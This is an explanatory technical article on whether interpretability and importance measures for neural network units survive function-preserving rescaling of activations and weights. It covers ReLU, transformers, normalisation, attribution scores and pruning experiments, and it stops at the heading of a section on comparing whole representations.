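# Scale invariance of interpretability measures for neural network activations

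## What can be rescaled in a network without changing its output?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability research tries to explain which parts of the network respond to which features of the input, and how much each part matters to the output. Many interpretability measures rely on the size of the numbers inside the network. A researcher may label a unit a dog detector because it outputs large numbers for pictures of dogs, or call it important because it outputs large numbers in general.

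In many networks, the size of a unit's activations is partly arbitrary. If we divide the activations by twenty and multiply the unit's outgoing weights by twenty, the network gives the same output for every input. A measure is scale-invariant if its value stays the same under a stated kind of scaling. To judge which kinds matter, we need to know which rescalings leave a network's output unchanged.

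### Rescaling a ReLU unit

A hidden layer is a layer between a network's input and output, made up of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of all the units in a layer for one input form a vector, and the vectors for many inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Both the vector and the table are called representations. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, while activations vary from input to input.

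The fixed function is the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It has a property called positive homogeneity, which means that ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) for every s above 0. If z is positive, both sides equal sz, and otherwise both are zero. The property fails for negative s, since ReLU(−1) is 0 while −1 times ReLU(1) is −1.

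Now take a unit with incoming weights w, bias β and activation h(x) = ReLU(w·x + β), and let v be the outgoing weight through which some unit in the next layer reads it. The contribution to that next unit is v h(x). Multiply w and β by a positive number s, and divide v by s. The contribution becomes

(v/s) · ReLU(s(w·x + β)) = (v/s) · s · ReLU(w·x + β) = v h(x).

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by s makes its activations s times as large on every input. Dividing every outgoing weight by s then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The bias has to be scaled with the incoming weights because otherwise the unit would switch on for a different set of inputs. This combined operation is called a compensated rescaling.

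Each hidden unit has its own factor, which can be chosen independently of the factors of all other hidden units, whether in the same layer or a different one. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the rule for any feedforward ReLU network: if unit i has the factor λ_i, the weight from i to j is multiplied by λ_j/λ_i and the bias of j by λ_j, with the factors of input and output units fixed at 1. Rescaling leaves certain products of the parameters unchanged. In the one-unit network u·ReLU(vx + w), these products are uv and uw, as Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) point out in *Path-conditioned training*. In larger networks, the product of the weights along each path to the output stays the same.

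Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, checked this algebraic result numerically. After training a ReLU network with 20 hidden units, Terin drew 200 random sets of positive factors and compared the outputs before and after each rescaling. The largest average deviation was about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

### An example with two units

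Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, with activations a and b, and the network's output is 2a + 0.1b. The table gives the activations on four inputs, and then the result of dividing the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 20, which divides b by 20, and raising its outgoing weight from 0.1 to 2.

| Input | a | b | Output 2a + 0.1b | Rescaled b | Output 2a + 2 × rescaled b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
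| x1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x3 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x4 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 8.75 | 3.875 | 0.4375 | 3.875 |

All four outputs are the same. The mean activation of b, however, falls from 8.75 to 0.4375. Anyone who ranks the two units by mean activation puts b far ahead in the original network and a far ahead in the rescaled one, although no input could ever tell the two networks apart. (The published scores that suffer from this problem, and those that escape it, are the subject of the next section.)

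*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle that if an exact function-preserving transformation changes a quantity, that quantity is a property of the particular parameters, and the learned function does not determine it. The mean of b is such a quantity because rescaling changes it, but rescaling alone does not change the set of inputs on which b is above zero.

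Unlike compensated rescaling, uncompensated scaling multiplies activations without adjusting any weights. If b is divided by 20 but its outgoing weight stays at 0.1, the outputs become 2.05, 4, 0.1 and 6.025. The output on x3 was 2 before the change and is now 0.1. Researchers do this kind of scaling on purpose when they turn a unit up or down to see how the model responds, and in that setting the size of an activation matters. The effect of an activation's size depends on the weights that multiply it, and compensated rescaling changes both together so that the output stays the same.

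### Other activation functions

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known cases beyond ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope where ReLU would output zero, allows the same rescaling as ReLU. A unit that squares its input can also be rescaled, but multiplying its incoming weights by s multiplies the activation by s², so the outgoing weights must be divided by s². For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the only option is to flip the sign of both the incoming and outgoing weights.

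In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified which invertible linear maps of a layer can be applied before the activation function with the same result as applying some linear map after it. For ReLU, the only such maps reorder the units and multiply each by a positive factor. They also tested this on a small convolutional network for image recognition. At one layer they applied either a random reordering with random positive factors or a random rotation, froze everything up to that layer, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The later layers could largely learn to compensate for the reordering and rescaling, and the network lost much less accuracy than after a rotation.

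GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and many other transformers, is a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) about 1.95, so doubling the input multiplies the output by about 2.3. GELU(−1) is about −0.16 and GELU(−2) about −0.05, so doubling this negative input multiplies the output by about 0.3. No single change to the outgoing weight can undo both effects. For very large z the function is nearly the identity, so if the input is multiplied by s, the outgoing weight would have to be divided by s. This preserves the output for every z only when s is 1. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, list GELU, SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) and the logistic function as having no nontrivial scaling.

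Within the ordinary architecture, the shape of the GELU function fixes a unit's scale, so one cannot produce the exact counterexample above. One could put an explicit multiplier after each GELU and compensate for it, but that would add a new component to the architecture. The fixed scale does not make mean activation a good guide to importance in such networks, since outgoing weights still differ from unit to unit.

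### What transformers allow

Transformers allow exact rescalings even where their activation functions permit none. This is possible where the network multiplies two linear projections together, because a factor in one can cancel a factor in the other. Kim (2026) describes three such rescalings in *Same Function, Different Gradients*.

Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text, allows two rescalings. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position, and the dot product of a query with a key determines how strongly one position attends to another. Multiplying the head's query weights and biases by a nonzero constant c and dividing its key weights and biases by c leaves every dot product unchanged. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors weighted by attention strength, and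 passes the average through an output projection. Multiplying the value weights and biases by c and dividing the head's part of the output projection weights by c leaves the head's output unchanged. Each head can have its own pair of factors, one for each rescaling.

The remaining one concerns the feedforward part of the block. In Llama-style models this part is a SwiGLU layer, in which each hidden channel has the activation

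SiLU(gate projection of x) × (up projection of x),

and a down projection carries the channels back to the main vector. SiLU has no scaling symmetry, but the up projection sits outside it. Multiply one channel's up weights by c, divide its down weights by c, leave the gate alone, and the channel's activation is c times as large while its contribution stays the same. So a SwiGLU channel has the same freedom as a ReLU unit, one factor per unit, and the two-unit example carries over to it without change. A hidden unit in a GPT-2-style GELU layer does not have this freedom.

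Some design choices in recent models slightly limit which rescalings are possible. Under grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, and Kim notes that all the query heads in a group must then use the same factor. Rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, still allow scaling by a single number but rule out most other changes of basis. All these rescalings are exact in real arithmetic. In Kim's tests, no classifier changed a label, but among the language models, at one layer of GPT-2-large, the top next-token prediction changed in 0.0492% of cases because of finite precision.

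### Normalisation layers

Transformers also have normalisation layers, and these produce a different sort of insensitivity. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / √(mean(x²) + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole vector x by s has the same effect as replacing ε by ε/s². Unless the vector is tiny, scaling the whole layer by one factor therefore barely changes the normalised vector that later computations read. The same argument applies to LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing by their standard deviation, and adds a learned offset at the end.

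RMSNorm's output stays the same when all coordinates are scaled by the same positive factor, but generally changes when each has a separate factor. With all gains at 1 and ε ignored, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into about (0.85, 1.13), but it turns (3, 40) into about (0.11, 1.41), so scaling up the second coordinate shrinks the first. Kozyra and Bronstein make the corresponding point about LayerNorm. Batch normalisation, which is more common in image networks, standardises each unit separately across a batch of inputs. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it therefore cancels a positive factor on any one unit's incoming weights, with no compensation needed later in the network.

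Transformers are not entirely indifferent to the overall size of their internal vectors, because of the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. A layer turns x into x + F(Norm(x)). If someone multiplies x by 10 halfway through the network, Norm(x) is unchanged and the next layer adds the same F, but to a sum ten times as large, so its relative influence drops by a factor of ten. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports a matching pattern in small trained models. A stack of attention layers with LayerNorm and no residual connections easily became insensitive to the scale of its input, with the bias in the input projection as the only source of error. In a full transformer, the residual stream also interfered, and training compensated by making the attention outputs larger than the vectors they were added to.

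Rescaling the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour requires multiplying the initial embeddings and the output of every layer by the same factor, which the final normalisation then removes. Even then, the invariance is only approximate because of ε, so Kim leaves such near-symmetries out of the tests. Residual connections also restrict rescaling in ReLU networks, where Godfrey and colleagues show that layers joined by these connections must share the same factors.

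### Rescaling in practice

Engineers rescale trained networks in practice to prepare them for quantisation, which stores each number in a few bits and works badly when some numbers are far larger than others. Kim describes two methods that first even out the ranges. Data-free quantisation equalises weight ranges across adjacent layers by exploiting the scaling behaviour of the activation function, and SmoothQuant moves scale out of the activations and into the weights that multiply them. The rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, although the rounding that follows alters it slightly. A researcher who records activations after the rescaling can get quite different magnitudes from one who records them before it.

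Models that nobody has deliberately rescaled also come out of training slightly unbalanced. In the eight public checkpoints that Kim examined, equalising the norms of paired projections required rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077, far milder than the factor of 20 in the example. These imbalances are evidence that the scale is arbitrary, but only weak evidence about how much it distorts measurements in an ordinary model.

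### Three kinds of invariance

Calling a measure "scale-invariant" says little until one names the scaling. Three kinds will come up repeatedly.

- **Invariance to common scaling:** the value stays the same when every activation in the layer grows or shrinks by one positive factor.
- **Invariance to per-unit scaling:** the value stays the same when each unit has its own positive factor.
- **Invariance to any increasing transformation of each unit:** the value stays the same when each unit's activations pass through a function that preserves their order, such as squaring (for activations that are never negative) or taking the logarithm (for positive ones).

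Each kind implies those above it in the list. The data from the two-unit example separate them:

| Measure | Original | a and b both × 10 | b ÷ 20 | b squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of b | 8.75 | 87.5 | 0.4375 | 131.25 |
| Share of b in the layer's total activation | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Largest activation of b ÷ mean of b | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.05 |
| Order of the inputs by b | x3, x1, x4, x2 | same | same | same |

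The share of b is invariant only to common scaling, so the rescalings that ReLU and SwiGLU units permit can change it, but they do not change the ratio of maximum to mean. The ordering of inputs is invariant to every transformation in the table, including squaring b. This is more invariance than the network's symmetry requires, because no change to an outgoing weight can undo the squaring, and a network with b squared generally computes a different function. A measure with this strongest kind of invariance therefore fails to distinguish some networks that behave differently.

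All three definitions concern only the activations. A measure that also uses the weights can be unaffected by compensated rescaling without having any of these invariances. For example, the mean of b multiplied by its outgoing weight is 8.75 × 0.1 = 0.875 in the original network and 0.4375 × 2 = 0.875 in the rescaled one. Under uncompensated scaling by 1/20, the weight stays at 0.1 and the product falls to about 0.044, which is correct if the measure is meant to track what b contributes to the output.

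## Which importance and attribution scores change when a neuron is rescaled?

Compensated rescaling changed the mean activation of b, but not the product of that mean and the outgoing weight. Most scores that researchers use to rank units behave like one of these two quantities. We can tell which from a score's formula by checking how each quantity in it scales and whether the factors cancel.

Suppose a hidden unit has activation h, incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, and F is the number we want to explain, such as the network's output for one class or its loss. Compensated rescaling by s turns h into sh, w into sw and v into v/s. This divides the derivative ∂F/∂h by s, because raising the new activation by 1 has the same effect as raising the old one by 1/s.

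### Statistics, norms and raw gradients

Rescaling a unit by a factor s multiplies its mean activation by s and its activation variance by s². It also multiplies the norm of the incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) by s and divides the norm of the outgoing weights by s, so the unit can rise in a ranking by one norm and fall in a ranking by the other. Gradients scale inversely to the variable they are taken with respect to, so rescaling divides the gradient with respect to the activation or the incoming weights by s and multiplies the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights by s.

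The table shows these scores, and several explained in the following paragraphs, for the two-unit network with output 2a + 0.1b. In the last column, b is divided by 20 as before, so s is 1/20.

| Score | Factor | a | b | b ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | s | 1.5 | 8.75 | 0.4375 |
| Variance of the activation | s² | 1.25 | 54.69 | 0.137 |
| Outgoing weight (here also the gradient) | 1/s | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
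| Mean of activation × gradient | 1 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Zero ablation: mean drop in output | 1 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mean ablation: mean squared change in output | 1 | 5 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Variance × squared outgoing weight | 1 | 5 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Activation set to 5: mean absolute change in output | none fixed | 7 | 0.625 | 9.125 |
| Noise of standard deviation 1: standard deviation of the change in output | 1/s | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

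All the scores with a factor of 1 rank a above b in both networks. Rescaling reverses the order when the units are ranked by variance or mean activation. It also reverses the order when the score comes from setting the activation to 5, but in the opposite direction.

### Activation times gradient, and conductance

In the product of activation and gradient, the factors s and 1/s cancel. This product, h · ∂F/∂h, is the rate at which F changes with a multiplier m on the unit's activation, evaluated at the normal value m = 1. It does not depend on the unit's scale because m changes the activation in proportion to its current value. Kim points out that some well-known pruning methods score attention heads by the derivative with respect to such a multiplier, or score channels by activation times gradient, and that reciprocal rescaling cancels in products of this kind.

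The product is only a first-order estimate of what would happen if the unit were silent. If F = ReLU(1 − h) and h is 3, the gradient is zero and so is the score, yet setting h to 0 would raise F from 0 to 1. Conductance deals with this by following the network along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. At each small step it multiplies the current gradient by the change in the unit's activation, and it then adds up the products:

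conductance of the unit = ∫ (∂F/∂h) dh along the path.

Every term contains one factor s and one factor 1/s, so rescaling leaves the total unchanged, as it does the simple product. In the two-unit network, with x2 as the baseline and x3 as the input, the output goes from 4 to 2. The conductance of a is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4 and that of b is 0.1 × (20 − 0) = 2, which sum to the output change of −2. In the rescaled network, the conductance of b is 2 × (1 − 0), which is again 2.

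### Ablation

Ablation replaces a unit's activation and records how the output changes. Zero ablation removes the contribution v·h, which compensated rescaling leaves unchanged. Mean ablation replaces h with the unit's average activation μ, so the contribution becomes vμ in the original network and (v/s)(sμ) = vμ in the rescaled one. Substituting the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input also gives the same result in both networks. The average has to come from the network under study. Using the old mean of 8.75 in the rescaled two-unit network would insert a value almost nine times the unit's largest output there.

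A fixed constant c contributes vc before rescaling and vc/s after it, and the table shows the effect on b. The effect of fixed-size noise also changes with rescaling. Setting the noise as a fraction of the unit's standard deviation avoids this. For b, noise at 10% of its standard deviation produces output changes with a standard deviation of about 0.074 in both networks.

An ablation's result depends on the replacement constant because the later weights stay frozen. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas et al., 2025) proves that any replacement value independent of the data, whether zero, the mean or a random draw, loses the same amount of information about the target. A readout refitted to the ablated layer could therefore do equally well with any of them. The trained network's readout is frozen, so a constant of unusual size disturbs it more.

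### Variance in pruning

Pruning, the removal of units to make a network smaller, puts these differences to a practical test, because the score decides which units go. Variance-based pruning replaces the units of lowest variance with their means and adds the resulting constant contributions to the next layer's biases. The idea is that a unit that hardly varies carries little information. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, shows what the score leaves out. When the mean μ_j replaces the activation a_j of unit j, the input to the next layer changes by (μ_j − a_j) times the unit's column of outgoing weights W_j. The average squared length of that change is

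Var(a_j) · ‖W_j‖².

Asiaee's score is this product, which equals the squared error in the network's final scores when the unit feeds directly into them. Proposition 2 of the paper states that compensated rescaling of a ReLU unit multiplies its variance by s² but leaves the product unchanged. Rescaling each unit by its own factor can therefore produce any ranking by variance, as long as no unit has zero variance.

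To measure the effect of rescaling, Asiaee took two trained image classifiers, a small convolutional network with 256 units before the output layer and a ResNet-56 with 64, and rescaled each of these units by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. Asiaee then used each method to choose half of the units to keep, once in the original network and once in the rescaled copy, and measured agreement by the Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. Two random halves share about a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, so chance gives about 1/3. The product score gave identical selections in every case (overlap 1.000). Variance alone gave overlaps of 0.346 on the small network and 0.374 on the ResNet, compared with 0.333 and 0.356 for random selection. Narrowing the factors to between 0.1 and 10 raised the overlaps for variance only to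 0.371 and 0.389.

The two scores perform much more similarly in the unrescaled networks. Asiaee tested the reduced networks by swapping activations from one input into the processing of another and checking whether the full and reduced networks still predicted the same class. When half of the small network's units were kept, the two networks agreed in 67.5% of cases under the product score and 66.6% under variance, which was not a statistically significant difference. Under the strongest rescaling, agreement was 13.1 percentage points higher with the product score.

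Asiaee also pruned the last feedforward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and trained each pruned model for ten more epochs. All six selection methods gave final accuracies within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%, and random selection gave the highest single result, 85.30%. Each figure comes from one run, and the layer is too redundant for this test to distinguish good scores from bad ones. The case for the product score therefore depends on its invariance and on what happens after the model is rescaled.

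### Attributions to the input

Many attribution methods score input features, such as pixels or words, rather than internal units. If the definition of such a score uses only the function from input to output, the score is the same for any two networks that compute the same function. It therefore doesn't change when a neuron is rescaled in a way that preserves the network's function. Examples are the gradient of the output with respect to the input; integrated gradients, which averages that gradient along a path from a baseline; and occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and records the change in the output.

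Kim confirmed this on a vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise small photographs. After rescaling the value and output projections of all its attention layers, Kim compared the old and new gradients with respect to the pixels on 32 images. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.99998 for every image. These gradients do depend on the scale of the pixels, and feeding the network values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes them 255 times as large. But the pixel scale is a choice everyone can see, whereas the scale of a hidden unit is an accident of training or later processing.

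Layer-wise relevance propagation is a harder case, because it scores the input but uses the internal activations to do so. It starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and divides it among the units layer by layer on the way back to the input. If unit k has relevance R_k, then unit i in the layer below receives

R_k · h_i w_ik / Σ_j h_j w_jk,

where w_ik is the weight from i to k. Suppose we rescale unit i. The product h_i w_ik stays the same, so the unit receives the same relevance as before. Now suppose we rescale unit k. All its incoming weights are s times as large, which multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, and the factor cancels again.

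A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to keep it away from zero. For a unit whose summed input z_k is positive, the share becomes h_i w_ik / (z_k + ε). After rescaling it equals h_i w_ik / (z_k + ε/s), so it depends on the unit's scale. On input x4, b is an active ReLU unit, so its summed input equals its activation, which is 5 in the original two-unit network and 0.25 in the rescaled one. With ε set to 0.25, large enough to make the effect visible, b passes on 5/5.25 or 95% of its relevance in the first network and 0.25/0.5 or 50% in the second. The input features behind b then appear about half as important, although the function is the same. Setting ε as a fraction of each unit's typical input would restore the invariance. Rules that divide relevance by squared weights alone, without the activations, are also unsafe between hidden layers, but not at the input layer,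 where any rescaling of the units would be noticed.

### Ratios within one unit

A score can also be safe without any weights or gradients if it divides one statistic of a unit by another of the same kind. The class selectivity index measures how strongly a unit prefers one class of inputs:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean over the other classes. Rescaling multiplies all the means by s, and the factor cancels. If x1 and x3 are pictures of dogs and x2 and x4 pictures of cats, b has means of 15 and 2.5 and an index of 12.5/17.5, or 0.71. After division by 20 the means are 0.75 and 0.125, and the index is still 0.71. Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which brings back a slight dependence on scale for units that are nearly silent.

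The selectivity index does not change when a unit is rescaled, whether or not the outgoing weights are adjusted. It therefore does not measure how much the unit affects the output. If the outgoing weight of b were zero, b would have no effect on the output, but its selectivity would still be 0.71. A high index is evidence about what a unit responds to, but testing whether that response affects the output requires ablation or a gradient product.

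### Rankings by raw gradients

Raw parameter gradients fail most broadly under rescaling. Kim studied scores that rank attention heads by the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a head's weights. Let A and B be a head's paired weight matrices, such as its query and key weights, and let a compensated rescaling divide A by c and multiply B by c. Kim proved that if every component can be rescaled independently and has nonzero gradients, choosing the right factors can produce any ranking without changing the model's function.

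The proof is short. Rescaling multiplies the gradient norm of A by c and divides that of B by c. If the squared norms were originally p and q, the squared joint score of the component becomes

S(c)² = p c² + q/c².

The squared score has a minimum, 2√(pq), but no maximum, and varying c can give it any value from that minimum up. We can therefore rank the components in any order by assigning them different target squared scores in that order, all above every component's minimum, and solving a quadratic equation in c² for each component. For example, if one head has p = 4 and q = 1 and another has p = q = 1, their squared scores before rescaling are 5 and 2, so the first head ranks higher. Setting c to 3 for the second head raises its squared score to about 9.1, which ranks it above the first.

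The theorem covers standard attention heads, SwiGLU channels and, under grouped-query attention, whole groups of heads. The incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU unit also meet its conditions. Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, and reversed the ranking of all 12 heads without changing any prediction, using scaling factors between 0.159 and 4.53.

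Kim also tested factors chosen less carefully than the theorem's, in 66 audits of models fine-tuned for GLUE, a collection of English text-classification tasks. Each audit took one attention layer and one pair of projections, gave the 12 heads fixed factors from 0.125 to 10, checked that the predictions had not changed, and compared the three heads with the largest gradient norms before and after. The median overlap was one head out of three, or 1/3, compared with an average of 1/4 for two random choices of three heads out of 12. Rescaling also affected private training methods that shrink any example's gradient above a threshold. A median of 20.8% of the examples crossed the threshold in one direction or the other.

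In a second experiment, Kim ranked the heads of all layers together and removed the lowest 15%. The most extreme result came from ELECTRA, another language model, on sentiment classification. Before any heads were removed, the original and the rescaled copy made the same predictions, with an accuracy of 95.18%. Of the 22 heads listed for removal in each, 18 were the same. Removing the heads listed for the original reduced accuracy to 50.92%, about chance for a two-way task, while removing those listed for the rescaled copy reduced it only to 94.84%. The original's list included every head in the final layer, and the rescaled copy's list included all but two of them.

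The bad list came from the model as published, and rescaling happened to improve it by disturbing a poor ranking. The 44-point gap shows that the raw gradient norm was a bad guide to begin with, and that it made a decisive choice depend on an arbitrary property of the weights. The gap does not measure the harm that rescaling does. The best-known head-pruning scores use the products described above, which rescaling does not change, rather than raw norms.

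### How uneven are ordinary checkpoints?

Kim calls the strongest rescaling factors stress tests and, for comparison, measured how unequal the paired projections are in the eight public checkpoints mentioned earlier. For queries and keys, the larger norm exceeded the smaller by at most 18.7%. For values and outputs, the maximum was 42.9%, and on average 5.2% of a model's heads exceeded 25%. Fine-tuning DistilBERT on film reviews for three epochs left the summary figures unchanged to three decimal places.

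Gradient descent and weight decay both help explain this balance. Kim cites a result that idealised gradient descent conserves the difference between the squared norms of two such factors, so pairs that start small and equal remain nearly equal. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that most training runs include, also favours balance. For a ReLU unit, the penalty is proportional to s²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/s², which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing norms match.

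Kim also tested a mild set of factors, from 0.5 to 2. In 324 audits of DistilBERT, the mean overlap of the top three heads was 0.787 with mild factors and 0.512 with the strongest. In pruning tests with mild factors, the choice of heads shifted the accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger language model, by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task and by less than one point on sentiment classification. Kim argues that any decision that changes under the mild factors can be changed by variation of the size found in ordinary checkpoints, but this claim is stronger than the measurements support. The largest mild factor is four times the smallest, whereas the factors needed to balance the public models differ by a ratio of about 1.3.

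One of Kim's pruning experiments allows a more direct test by comparing a published model with its own balanced version. In this model, the natural imbalance made little difference. Kim removed 28 of RoBERTa's 144 heads on the paraphrase task over four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time. Removing the lowest-scoring heads left accuracy at 89.22% for the published model and 88.24% for the balanced version. Removing the highest-scoring heads left both at 68.63%, compared with 82.11% for the deliberately rescaled copy.

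The paired projections in an unmodified checkpoint should thus be roughly balanced, and a ranking by raw gradients should be similar to one computed after balancing. This does not hold for a model that engineers have rescaled to prepare it for quantisation. Balance also concerns only how scale is divided within a pair, so two units with balanced weights can still have activations of very different sizes.

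### Kim's remedies

Kim tested three ways to remove the dependence on the rescaling of pairs. Balancing multiplies one matrix of each pair and divides the other so that their norms become equal, and only then computes the gradients. Any two rescaled copies of a model lead to the same balanced version. The path-normalised score multiplies the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient and combines the products:

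√( Σ_p ‖θ_p‖² ‖∇_p‖² ),

where θ_p is a block of the head's weights and ∇_p the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The factors cancel within each product, as they do in activation times gradient. Function-space ablation removes a head's output and measures the root mean square change in the model's output scores.

With each of the three methods, the top three heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. Balancing also gave identical lists of heads, and so identical accuracy, in all 14 experiments that pruned across layers. Balancing and path normalisation need little beyond the gradients one would compute anyway, while ablation needs a separate run of the model for every head.

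None of these remedies makes a ranking good. Balancing ensures that both copies of ELECTRA lose the same heads, but Kim warns that removing those heads can still damage the model. Ablation directly measures the effect on the output, but only of removing one head at a time.

The three remedies also assume that the components are uniquely defined, which is not true for LoRA. LoRA adapts a large model by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Researchers sometimes score the product's individual coordinates, each made up of one column of B and one row of A. But for any invertible matrix G, replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A mixes the coordinates without changing the product. Kim proves that deleting "coordinate 3" can then change the product by an arbitrarily large amount, depending only on G. Even ablation gives no definite answer here, because what is removed depends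 on G. ReLU units don't have this problem, since their activation function does not allow such mixing.

For such products, Kim proposes a quotient-space score. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to BA and keeps only the part along directions in which small changes to A and B can move BA. Kim proves that the norm of this part is the same for every G and can be computed from the gradients of A and B with some small matrix inversions. The score applies to the adapter as a whole, not to single coordinates, for which no invariant score exists.

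### Comparing units across layers

Cancellation within a product does not make scores from different layers comparable. Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of five units. They then set each of the 150 units to zero in turn, recorded the loss of accuracy, and tested which importance scores had predicted it. The table shows some of the rank correlations between score and accuracy loss, on a scale from −1 to 1.

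| Score | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | All units pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Norm of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Activation × gradient (mean absolute value) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

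Within each layer, removing units with a higher product of activation and gradient tended to cause slightly more damage. Across all 150 units, the relation reversed. Gutknecht and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in scale between the layers, which dominate the pooled values. The norms of outgoing weights show the same reversal, partly because a unit that feeds a wider layer has more weights to add up.

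These networks use tanh units with activations rounded to eight levels, so the compensated rescaling of ReLU units does not apply to them and arbitrary scale factors cannot explain the reversal. Activation times gradient, which such factors would not affect in a ReLU network, also performed poorly here. The units were mostly saturated, with activations close to −1 or 1 for nearly every input, so activation statistics did little to distinguish them. Because a saturated unit is far from zero, the gradient at its current value may be a poor guide to the effect of forcing it to zero.

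Vulnerability, the score that Gutknecht and colleagues propose, is the share of the layer's information about the correct digit that disappears if one loses the unit and keeps all the others. It depends only on how often each pattern of activations occurs with each digit, so rescaling a unit, or relabelling its eight levels with other numbers, would not change it. Because it is a share, it has the same meaning in every layer. It was the only score with a significant correlation in all three layers. However, the calculation is easy with five units of eight levels each, and the result comes from one architecture on one simple task.

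### The "features per dimension" dispute

The scale of weights can also distort measures of how much a layer represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies small networks that compress many input features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. It estimates the number of features per hidden dimension by summing the squared entries of the weight matrix W and dividing by the number of hidden dimensions. This estimate makes sense if each represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1 and every other feature has one of length near 0, because the sum is then roughly the number of represented features.

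A critic objected that "features per dimension" can change even when a classifier's predicted class does not. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying one weight matrix by 3 also triples all later activations. The class with the highest score stays the same, but "features per dimension" grows ninefold. The objection is slightly imprecise, because tripling the final scores makes the classifier more confident. Dividing the next layer's weights by 3 fixes this by keeping the probabilities the same too.

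The defender replied that the weights in the model of Elhage and colleagues cannot be rescaled without changing its output. The model uses the same matrix to compress the input x and to reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx), apart from a bias, and no final step discards the overall scale. Take two features, one hidden dimension and W = (1, −1). The input (1, 0) compresses to 1, and the model correctly reconstructs it as ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0). The measure gives 2 features per dimension, which is also correct. With W = (3, −3), the measure gives 18, but the reconstruction is (9, 0), nine times too large, so training would never settle there. Because the reconstruction error fixes the scale of W, the size of the weights is meaningful in this model. The critic accepted this point, and the defender agreed that the measure does not carry over to other models.

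Elhage and colleagues also defined a finer measure, the dimensionality of a single feature. To compute it, scale the feature's weight vector to length 1, take its dot product with the weight vector of every feature, including its own, and sum the squares. The dimensionality is the squared length of the original vector divided by this sum. Multiplying all of W by 3 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 9, so both features in the example keep a dimensionality of 1/2. The measure can change, however, when hidden dimensions are scaled by different factors. In a layer with two hidden dimensions, two features with the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a dimensionality of 1. If we triple the second hidden dimension, the vectors become (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the dimensionality of each feature falls to about 0.61. In an ordinary network with separate weights for the next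 layer, dividing that layer's weights for the second hidden dimension by 3 would keep the output the same.

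## Which comparisons of whole representations change under rescaling?

The dimensionality of a feature changed when two hidden dimensions had different scaling factors, because unequal factors change the directions of the vectors that the measure compares. Researchers also compare activation vectors for other purposes, such as finding inputs that a model treats alike, checking whether two networks have learned similar representations, or matching a network's layers to brain recordings. Each of these comparisons combines all of a layer's units into one number, so a unit with large activations can dominate the result.

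### Distances and angles between two inputs

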